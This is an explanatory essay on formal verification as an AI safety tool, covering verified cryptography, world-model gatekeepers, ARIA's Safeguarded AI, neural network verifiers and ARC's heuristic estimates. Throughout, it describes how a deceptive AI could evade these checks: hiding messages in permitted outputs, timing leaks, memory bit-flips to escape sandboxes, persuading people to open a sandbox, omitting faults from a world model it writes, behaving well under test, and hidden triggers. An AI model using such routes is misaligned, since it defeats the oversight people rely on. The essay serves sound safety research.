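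One practical example of a theorem about software concerns a small routine from ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. The routine finds the remainder of x divided by 3,329 without performing a division. It multiplies x by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits to get a quotient, and subtracts 3,329 times that quotient from x. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671. The theorem's precondition is that x is less than 6,658, and its postcondition is that the result is the correct remainder and the program does not crash.

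A tester could try all 6,658 inputs to this routine. A proof can cover every input to a larger routine in the same algorithm, which takes 256 numbers below 3,329 and so has more than 10^900 possible inputs, too many to test.

During a proof, Microsoft's agents may not change the specification, the program or the list of assumptions without explicit human approval, so an agent cannot make its task easier by weakening what it has to prove. The first proof about ML-KEM's central transformation took about six months, but an agent can now specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues do not say how much of this speedup is due to AI, because their other tools improved too.

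In the process, they found minor flaws in existing code. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, test builds of Windows already use the verified code for ML-KEM and for SHA-3, a standard for computing digital fingerprints of data.

### What the proofs leave out

The trusted base for SymCrypt includes the Rust compiler, the two translation programs and the processor, as well as Lean's kernel. Some proofs also use shortcuts that rely on compiled code to calculate correctly, and Trail of Bits exploited this kind of reliance in its fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DeepMind's approach does not rely on the compiler, but it depends more heavily on a model of the processor.

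Even a perfect trusted base wouldn't make up for a bad requirement. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Two cryptographers showed the following year that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST dropped the method in 2014, after press reports that the National Security Agency had planted a backdoor in it. A verified implementation would have had the same weakness. Requirements can also be missing because, as Metz notes in the New York Times, designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

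Specifications often omit timing. Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. A theorem that it accepts only the correct password would be true, but an attacker who can measure the response time can learn how many letters were right and find the password one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this cuts the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208. SymCrypt's programmers write code whose running time should not depend on secrets, but the proofs do not cover this property, so Microsoft tests the compiled code for leaks separately.

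Hardware can also behave differently from the model used in the proof. On some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads the same rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows it has no permission to change. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not cover such an attack. An AI system that can run code of its own choosing might cause this fault deliberately.

Other risks lie in components outside the proof. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* points out that DeepMind's proofs cover conversations between two people, but not group chats or the Signal app as a whole. The proofs also assume that certain cryptographic functions are secure and do not verify their code. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a malicious app that uses libsignal correctly but also copies messages, which would leak even though the encryption works as the theorem requires.

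A deceptive programmer, human or AI, would look for these gaps. Cryptography is unusually well protected because a standard typically defines the one correct output for each input, counting any random numbers as part of the input. A programmer therefore can't hide a message in the output, as one could in the sorting routine by choosing the order of people aged 40, but could still leak information through timing. Most software has no such standard, and a specification that allows several outputs also lets the programmer choose among them for a hidden purpose.

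### The proposal to require proofs everywhere

In *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that AI systems more capable than people should come with proofs that they meet requirements set by humans. The code these systems write and the hardware they use would also need proofs, and the hardware would run only code that has a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because proofs are much easier to check than to find, people could control a system much more intelligent than themselves without having to outwit it.

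The results from Signal and SymCrypt considerably weaken the objection, easy to make in 2023, that proofs about real software require too much work, at least for well-specified code. They do less to support the rest of the proposal, because people still had to decide what the proofs should establish. Tegmark (2026) divides the work the same way in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, with humans writing specifications and AI agents writing proofs. His slides present Signal Shot, a separate project to verify Signal's code in stages.

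A more basic objection is that most harmful acts are not software errors. If a chatbot persuades an employee to hand over a password, the program that displays its messages has worked correctly. The software also works correctly if an AI system commits fraud through an ordinary bank transfer, or gives a government bad advice that serves the system's own ends. None of these acts requires a memory error or a wrong calculation, so a proof that the software has no such faults would not prevent them.

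Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme could in principle forbid these acts too, since its requirements can cover anything people can define precisely. But a rule against manipulation would need a formal account of what the listener believes and how a message changes those beliefs. A rule against physical harm would need a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, called a world model. Both are far harder to write than a standard for encryption. The system people most want to constrain is also usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from instructions that someone can check against a standard.

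### Containing a system without trusting it

Verified software is more immediately useful for containing an AI system. Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox to limit which files and networks the agents can reach. An agent that finds a bug in the sandbox may be able to escape. If the isolation software is proven to meet its specification, the agent can't escape this way.

The seL4 team later extended its original proof to show that, in a suitable configuration, the kernel prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission. This holds for every program that could run on the kernel, including one written by an AI that wants to escape. Such an AI might recognise a test and behave well to pass it, but its behaviour can't affect whether the theorems are true.

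The guarantee still depends on the permissions people grant. If an administrator gives an agent network access by mistake, a verified kernel will allow it. seL4's theorems also don't rule out leaks through timing, and they don't cover an unverified program with wide permissions that the agent can trick into acting on its behalf. An attacker needs only one open route, so if one component is proven secure, the attacker may target another.

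A useful AI system also needs some way to communicate with people. Verification can ensure that a contained system sends its text only to the intended reader, without anyone having to judge the system's intentions. But the text could still persuade that reader to open the sandbox.

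## Proving safety against a model of the world

Proofs about software go no further than the system's outputs. Proving that a system won't cause harm also requires a world model that connects those outputs to their consequences.

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen others, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. They argue that AI systems able to cause serious harm should come with a numerical safety guarantee, much as society demands of aircraft and nuclear power plants. They think tests alone cannot provide one, partly because a system may detect that it is being tested.

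### World model, specification and verifier

The approach has three parts. The world model takes a state of the surroundings and an action, and returns the probabilities of what could happen next, or a set of possible probabilities if the true ones are unknown. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier takes the world model, the specification and the AI's policy, which is the rule the AI uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The verifier returns a bound on the probability that the policy breaks the specification, ideally with a certificate that others can check.

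The guarantee then has this form: under world model M, policy P violates specification S with probability at most e. In symbols,

Pr_M(P violates S) ≤ e.

If M contains a set of possible probabilities, the bound has to hold for all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
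| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data. 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against known scientific models. 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics. 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: the opinions of human judges. 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few properties. 4: formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some concepts. 5: AI-written rules whose every part people have audited | 6: hand-written formal rules for safety in general. 7: everything people might want, in every context |
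| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee. 1–2: ordinary tests. 3–5: randomised tests and automated searches for failures | 6–7: searches that would cover every case if they ran for ever | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has missed. 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Human rating is a level 1 specification here. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs because people only have to understand the proof checker, as with the Riemann proof.

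The verifier can also act as a gatekeeper between an untrusted AI and the world:

1. People approve a world model, a specification and a maximum risk e.
2. The AI proposes an action, or a policy for a limited period, with a certificate that the risk is at most e.
3. A simple checker tests the certificate against the approved model and specification.
4. If the certificate passes, the proposal goes ahead. Otherwise a trusted backup controller takes over.
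5. A monitor compares events with the model's predictions and also switches to the backup if they disagree.

As with a mathematical proof, nobody has to understand the AI or believe anything it says.

### A power grid within its limits

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests using such methods to balance an energy grid, among other uses. A simplified version of this case, with invented numbers, shows what a certificate might contain.

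A European grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when people use more power than the grid generates, and rises when they use less. Suppose the specification is that it must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz for a whole day. Once a minute, an AI proposes a change in generation. The world model has two rules:

- A change in generation shifts the frequency at once by a known amount, u.
- During the following minute, faults and changes in demand move it by no more than 0.2 Hz either way, except with a probability of at most one in two billion.

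Let x be the current deviation from 50 Hz and u the AI's proposed adjustment, both in Hz. If the new deviation, x + u, is between −0.3 and +0.3, an ordinary disturbance can't push it past 0.5 in either direction. So the checker only has to test whether −0.3 ≤ x + u ≤ 0.3. At 49.6 Hz, x is −0.4, and the checker accepts any increase from 0.1 to 0.7 Hz. If it rejects a proposal, the backup controller needs to move the frequency by at most 0.2 Hz to bring it back into the safe range.

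Therefore, if a grid is within its limits at the start of one minute, it is also within them at the start of the next, unless there is an extraordinary disturbance. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance of at least one such disturbance in a day has an upper bound, e, of 1,440 in two billion, which is less than one in a million.

Real systems have many more variables, but engineers can use the same idea by looking for a mathematical function that marks out a region the system will not leave. Finding such a function may be very hard, so Ammann's plan is to have AI search for it and to keep the checker small.

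The guarantee covers only the frequency. Like whoever wrote the sorting routine, the AI could hide information in its choice among the permitted options. It could also wear out one company's power stations while keeping the frequency perfect.

The figure of one in two billion is also questionable. Two billion minutes is about 3,800 years, so nobody can have got that number by counting past disturbances. It must come from an assumption, such as that large power stations fail independently of one another. If one software fault could shut down several of them together, the proof would still be valid, but the true risk might be thousands of times higher.

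### What model error does to the bound

Suppose that someone has proved a bound of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is inadequate. If it is inadequate, the proof says nothing, and the only safe assumption is that a violation could be certain. The overall bound is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. Tightening the proof from one in a million to one in a billion would make almost no difference. Halving the doubt about the model would halve the overall bound.

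This figure is too pessimistic for ordinary engineering, where a flawed model often does no damage. If only one inadequate model in ten led to a violation, the risk would be about 0.1%. The pessimistic figure is more reasonable for a deceptive AI, because the AI can search for plans that look safe under the model but are dangerous in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a simple measure used in a specification may track harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

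The risk of error also grows over time. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If each step is a minute and ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 87% for a day on the grid and 99.4% for an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for short periods and letting it continue only if it passes again. This helps only if the monitor notices errors between approvals, since 24 unmonitored one-hour periods in a row carry the same risk as a full day.

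The 1% is an unproven human estimate, made by people who know the model and have some idea of what it leaves out. But they can spend months judging a fixed document about the grid, whereas a rater has a few minutes to judge an answer that the AI wrote to win approval.

### Taking the worst plausible model

One response to model error is to rely on more than one model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) begin by imagining a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm, the others may outweigh the one who is right. If it always adopts the highest prediction, it can never underestimate the danger, but a single absurd theory that predicts harm from every action would stop it from doing anything.

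Their compromise is to take the highest prediction among the theories that remain plausible. A theory's plausibility comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies how likely the theory seemed at the start by how well it predicted the data since. Suppose that three theories remain:

| Theory | Plausibility given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.001% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

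The weighted average is about 0.8%, which would be too low if B or C were true. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories by plausibility and choose a cut-off, α. A theory stays on the list if its plausibility is at least α times the combined plausibility of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With α = 0.05, A and B stay and the bound is 2%. Lowering α to 0.005 keeps C as well and raises the bound to 60%.

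They prove that if the cut-off α is less than δ times the true theory's initial plausibility, the true theory will stay on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest risk predicted by any theory on the list is then an upper bound on the true risk. If the true theory had an initial plausibility of at least 10%, a cut-off of 0.05 gives less than 50% confidence in the bound, while a cut-off of 0.005 gives almost 95% but can keep more alarming theories on the list.

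Bengio and colleagues tried this in a small simulation. In each of 10,000 games, an agent could make up to 25 pulls on a machine with ten levers, for rewards that depended on one of 1,024 possible hidden patterns. If a reward exceeded a certain limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. With a very low α, the safeguard blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a high α, explosions were frequent, and the safeguard usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem holds, but the extra caution had no clear practical advantage in this test.

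The theorem also requires the true theory to be among the candidates. If every candidate leaves out the same fact about the world, the model-error problem returns, however many there are. Nobody can calculate the plausibilities exactly for realistic problems, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate them, as Bengio's later "Scientist AI" would. They say that stopping an agent from learning to exploit that network's mistakes is an open problem.

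The most interesting result for deception concerns sensor tampering. Suppose two theories differ only in whether harm depends on what actually happens or on what the sensors record. While the sensors work, no data can favour either theory, but with a low enough α both stay on the list. If the first theory treats tampering with the sensors as harmful, a cautious system has a reason to avoid tampering before it has ever happened. People still have to make sure that the list includes this theory.

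### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple also led a practical attempt at the approach, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original aim as combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a gatekeeper for other AI systems. The guarantees were meant to be like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

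The programme started in 2024 with three strands: tools for writing models and checking certificates, machine learning to make AI good at using those tools, and applications. Nine teams received funding for applications, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

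In November 2025 ARIA dropped much of this plan, cancelling the machine-learning strand just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no applicant. The £18 million set aside for this strand went to the tools.

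ARIA then dropped the second phase of physical applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress has since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

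By December 2026 the programme was concentrating on cybersecurity. ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million to see whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure, including code on Android devices and software that contains AI agents. The tools still have the wider purpose, and are meant to include a common language for models that mix physics, chance, software and neural networks, and a database that can reject a theorem that comes without a proof. Ammann expects the programme to end in late 2027.

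Gatekeepers for physical systems may still work, since ARIA changed course before trying one on a large scale. But there is more evidence for proofs about software, which now exist for products that billions of people use. The original idea of a proof-checking gatekeeper for a powerful AI acting in the physical world remains mostly a plan.

### People and biology

The most common objection is that nobody can write an adequate model of the things that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology are nowhere near having a complete set of formal rules. He adds that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees.

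In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws behind everyday experience are known. Another reader answered that nobody could work out from those laws how water freezes under pressure without having studied water. The reader's argument seems stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics does not supply.

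How hard it is to prove a DNA synthesis machine safe depends on the specification. Proving that it never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens takes little more than a verified string comparison, but a capable AI that wanted to cause harm would presumably design a sequence that was not on the list. Proving that the machine never makes anything harmful requires a model of what an arbitrary sequence would do in a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

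Even a world made entirely of software is hard to model fully. A reader in the same LessWrong discussion asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The program might do so through a series of normal requests. To rule this out, the model would have to include every other system the program could reach.

Proponents' first reply is to restrict the domain. Omohundro says he aims to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, so he would prove properties of cryptography, hardware and software designed to be provable, and would not need a theorem about everything an AI might do.

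Another approach is to replace predictions about people with generous limits on what they might do. The model lists every possible action, without probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe in every case. This works for a power grid, where the model needs only a limit on how fast demand can change, not an explanation of why people use electricity. It works badly for a chatbot, because if the model allows a reader to react to a message in any way, some of those reactions will be disastrous and the verifier will reject every message.

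Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can carry out a complicated plan to seize power only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, in which case people should be able to model the world too. I find this argument less convincing than it sounds.

An attacker needs to predict only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can translate into a human-readable model.

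Proponents' most general reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that with a world model, those beliefs are at least written down where others can challenge them. This is an advantage over an informal judgement that a system seems safe, but the written beliefs may still be false.

Restricting the domain also has drawbacks. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified tools, but he objects that offering these instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. ARIA's experience is consistent with his objection, since companies released powerful general systems without waiting for gatekeepers. A gatekeeper has no effect on an AI that acts through another channel, and Omohundro concedes that AI systems hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

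### The dispute over defining harm

A specification for a grid can be a pair of numbers, but one for a general assistant has to define harm, and people disagree about how to do that even in ordinary language.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. It gives every outcome a value from 0 to 1 and sets a default value for what would be normal in the situation. An action causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI gives a patient a drug that leaves her at 0.5, when another drug would have left her at 0.8. The AI has harmed her if the default is 0.7, but not if the default is 0.4, even though it chose the worse drug.

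The definition is precise, but the result of applying it depends on values and defaults that someone has to choose. An AI with its own aims could also pick whichever outcome above the default suited it best. Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying the definition in a complex world model would be very difficult.

ARIA's planned language would allow a different baseline, with a specification limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. This suits a warehouse robot better than a power grid controller, because doing nothing on a grid could cause a blackout, and almost any action would look good by comparison.

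Bengio and colleagues propose a system that would keep several interpretations of a rule written in ordinary language and act on the most cautious plausible one. This protects against committing to a wrong interpretation too early, but most actions harm somebody under some interpretation. A system that respected every interpretation might do nothing useful, and Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first of their open problems.

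Proponents answer that other approaches to AI safety also have to state what the system should aim for, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. They also want the public to help decide which risks are acceptable, instead of leaving that to a company's engineers. Both points are fair, but a number such as "one in a million" sounds more objective than a rater's approval, and readers may not notice that people had to settle the hardest question before the proof began.

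### When the suspect writes the model

No team could write a detailed model of an economy or a human body by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of it, as programs that calculate probabilities. But then the suspected AI, or one very like it, might write the model that people use to test its plans.

A deceptive AI would not need to put anything false in the model. In the grid example, it could knowingly leave out the one fault that shuts down several power stations at once. Every proof would still be correct and the checker would work perfectly, but the proofs would not cover that fault.

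The proponents' main defence is that people would audit the model instead of the AI's behaviour. The model stays the same while people examine it, whereas an AI may behave better when it recognises a test. Experts can compare the model with historical records and check whether it gives reasonable weight to models that scientists have already published. They can also finish the audit before the AI proposes any plan. Dalrymple and colleagues would use less capable AI systems for much of the proof work, and train them only on mathematics and computer science so that they learn little about the outside world.

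But an audit is still a human judgement, and omissions are harder to spot than errors. The Signal project needed a great deal of text that people have to trust, even though the software has a published design. Auditors would have no such design to check a model of a national grid against, and even less to check a model of human behaviour against. ARIA is therefore developing tools, which may rely on AI, to help auditors find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help with this work still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

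## Proofs and estimates about neural networks

A gatekeeper checks only what an AI proposes, but people can also try to prove something about the AI itself. A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and outputs another list. A claim about its outputs for every input in some range is therefore a mathematical statement that may have a proof.

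A claim to be proved about a neural network, like one about ordinary code, has a precondition and a postcondition. For a network that recognises road signs, the precondition could be that an image's colour values each differ by at most one step from those of a particular 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a stop sign. The postcondition could be that the network classifies the image as a stop sign. A single proof can cover all of the roughly 10^1,465 images that meet the precondition.

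### Bounding what a network can output

The standard method, bound propagation, starts from the range of possible inputs and works out, layer by layer, how large or small each neuron's output can be. For example, suppose a network has two neurons and its input x lies between −1 and 1. Neuron A outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and neuron B does the same with −x. The network's output is y = A + B, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5.

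A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement because it allows A and B to both equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The requirement is still true, since y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1.

A solver deals with this by splitting the problem into cases:

- If x is 0 or more, then B = 0 and A is at most 1, so y is at most 1.
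- If x is 0 or less, then A = 0 and B is at most 1, so y is at most 1.

Every input falls under one of these cases, which completes the proof. If the bound for a case is still too loose, the solver splits that case again. If it finds an input that breaks the requirement, it reports a counterexample.

Tighter bounds make some splits unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, A never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and B never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, which proves the requirement without splitting.

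In larger networks, solvers usually need both techniques. Each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Good bounds let a solver dismiss most cases in large groups, but not always. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes the problem as NP-complete, which means no known method is always fast.

### What verifiers can handle

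Researchers have compared verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, at an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round, held in Lisbon. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), gives detailed results for the previous round on 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, won the 2025 round. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

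| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Keeping a controlled system in a safe region | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Classifying images, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Classifying images, medium-sized network | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
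| Classifying images, VGG16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The aircraft problems show how much verifiers have improved. Each problem originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The second row covers the kind of proof the power grid example needed, for systems with two to six variables.

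The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about VGG16, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel, but it left 75 of 200 undecided for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain operations that are harder to bound. The designers of the transformer test had removed the images that were easy to verify, so the tool would do better on an ordinary selection. But they had also simplified the transformers to two or three layers, and language models have many more layers and billions of parameters.

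The sentence task is the most closely related to deception. In some of its sentences, people ask a chatbot whether it is human, and others are medical queries. A language model converts each sentence and several variations of it into points, each described by 30 numbers. A small network must then correctly classify every point in the smallest box around them. α,β-CROWN proved that it does so for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. The proofs cover a network of about 4,000 parameters that recognises a kind of sentence, not the language model that produced the points, and they don't establish that any chatbot answers truthfully.

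The verifiers also make mistakes. One set in the competition consists of 50 false requirements whose counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the set, found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the requirements as proved and CORA reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. The trusted base is therefore much larger than Lean's kernel. In the long run, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

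Nobody can yet write "never deceives" as a formula about a network's inputs and outputs, which is the form a verifier needs. A language model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. Whether that text deceives anyone depends on whether it is true, what the reader concludes from it, and whether any resulting false belief serves the system's goal, and none of this can be determined from the probabilities alone.

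The requirement would also have to hold for every possible conversation. A model that distinguishes 50,000 pieces of text can receive about 10^4,699 different prompts of 1,000 pieces. Proofs about images avoid both difficulties by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled and covering only slightly altered versions of it. If the label is wrong, the proof shows that the network gives the same wrong answer for all of those versions.

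### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A verifier treats a network as a series of arithmetic operations. Someone who understands how the network solves its task may be able to write a much shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list. If a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how often it is right, but this becomes infeasible as the lists get longer or the range of values grows.

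The networks give the most weight to the largest number and then copy it to the output. In outline, a shorter proof can check that a larger number always gets sufficiently more weight than a smaller one, and separately that the copying works. The weights also depend on the last number in the list, because the network computes them from that position. The proof therefore has to check about 64^3 = 262,144 combinations of a larger number, a smaller number and a last number, 64 times fewer than before.

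A proof that leaves out details gives a weaker guarantee. It must hold for the worst case of each omitted detail, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the network's real accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. They found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network's mechanism, and that more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

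Researchers who explain a network's behaviour can easily persuade themselves that a wrong explanation is right. If they base a compact proof on a wrong explanation, the bound will be loose but still true. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest grading explanations by how tight the bound is.

Gross and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The networks had a single layer and lacked components that nearly all language models have, and the researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation that accounts for most of what a component does leaves a small remainder with no visible pattern, and a proof has to assume that all the remainders add up in the same harmful direction. With 100 remainders of size 0.1, the total error is 10 in the worst case, but typically about 1 if their signs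 are random and unrelated. They therefore suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about the typical case.

### Estimates that can be revised

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, is trying to build a theory of heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates of mathematical quantities. Unlike the conclusion of a correct proof, a heuristic estimate can change when new facts come to light. ARC has described its work as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour.

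These arguments rest on the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Under this presumption, someone estimating a quantity treats two parts of it as unrelated until given a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians already reason this way about problems they can't solve. For example, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) cites Terence Tao, who used the presumption to explain why the abc conjecture in number theory should be true. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted exact rules for such reasoning but found no existing system that provided them.

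The two-neuron network shows how an estimate works and how it fails. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A and B then each average 1/4, so we can tell that y averages 1/2 without running the network. Each neuron is above zero half the time, so if they were independent, both would be above zero 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time. The true answer is 0, because x can't be positive and negative at once. The estimate should fall to 0 once we learn that B's input is the negative of A's. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this procedure, which starts by assuming that everything is independent and then updates as dependencies become known.

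The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example closer to AI safety. Suppose a network's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe happens once in 10^18 inputs. People would need about 10^18 tests to measure that rate directly. If they know the structure, they can measure the three conditions separately with about three million tests in total.

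But the three conditions might not be independent. If a single hidden trigger makes all of them true, the catastrophe happens on one in a million inputs, a trillion times as often as estimated. The grid certificate had the same weakness, because it relied on the assumption that power stations fail separately. A system that waits for a particular signal before it misbehaves would have this kind of correlation, so the reliability of the estimate depends on how thoroughly people have searched for reasons to revise it.

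### Matching random tests

ARC wants to use these estimates to improve training. In its simplest plan, developers build a "catastrophe detector", perhaps from several AI systems that investigate an output together. They then search for inputs likely to make the model produce outputs that set off the detector, and train the model to avoid such outputs. Random tests rarely help when catastrophes are rare, so ARC wants to estimate their probability from the network's structure instead. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and researches that problem separately.

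In 2025 ARC set itself a standard called the matching sampling principle. When a network's average output is estimated from N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, every network has a fairly short explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the average at least as accurately in about the same computing time. ARC requires the algorithm to answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

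The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but 100 test runs all give 1. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count those 100 outputs as 1 and keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs until it found a reason in the network's structure to change that estimate. This makes sense for a system that may recognise tests and may behave differently outside them, though it would be an odd way to treat an ordinary machine.

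Only an algorithm has to use the explanations, so ARC does not expect people to understand them. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, using a second program that monitors the network, and does not require the algorithm to check that the explanation is true. The second program would therefore be part of the trusted base, whereas a formal proof can be checked without trusting its author.

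By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that matched random sampling on several mathematical problems involving randomness, and it had partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained. Its largest result so far, from 2026, is for networks with random weights, as they are before training. The method passes an approximate description of the inputs through the network layer by layer, tracking averages, spreads and correlations.

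The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that mechanistic estimation needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy if the layers are wide enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. But it often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not adapted it to their hardware.

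The result for rare outputs matters more for safety. With a million random runs, testers will probably never see an output that occurs once in 100 million runs. Using a similar amount of computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%. ARC argues that if developers had equally good estimates for the most advanced models, they could catch a model that behaves well throughout training but would behave differently later.

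But a random network has learned nothing, so it cannot have learned to deceive. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the remaining step, extending the result to trained networks, to be much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of tiny trained networks. Even for one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider matching random sampling a major breakthrough.

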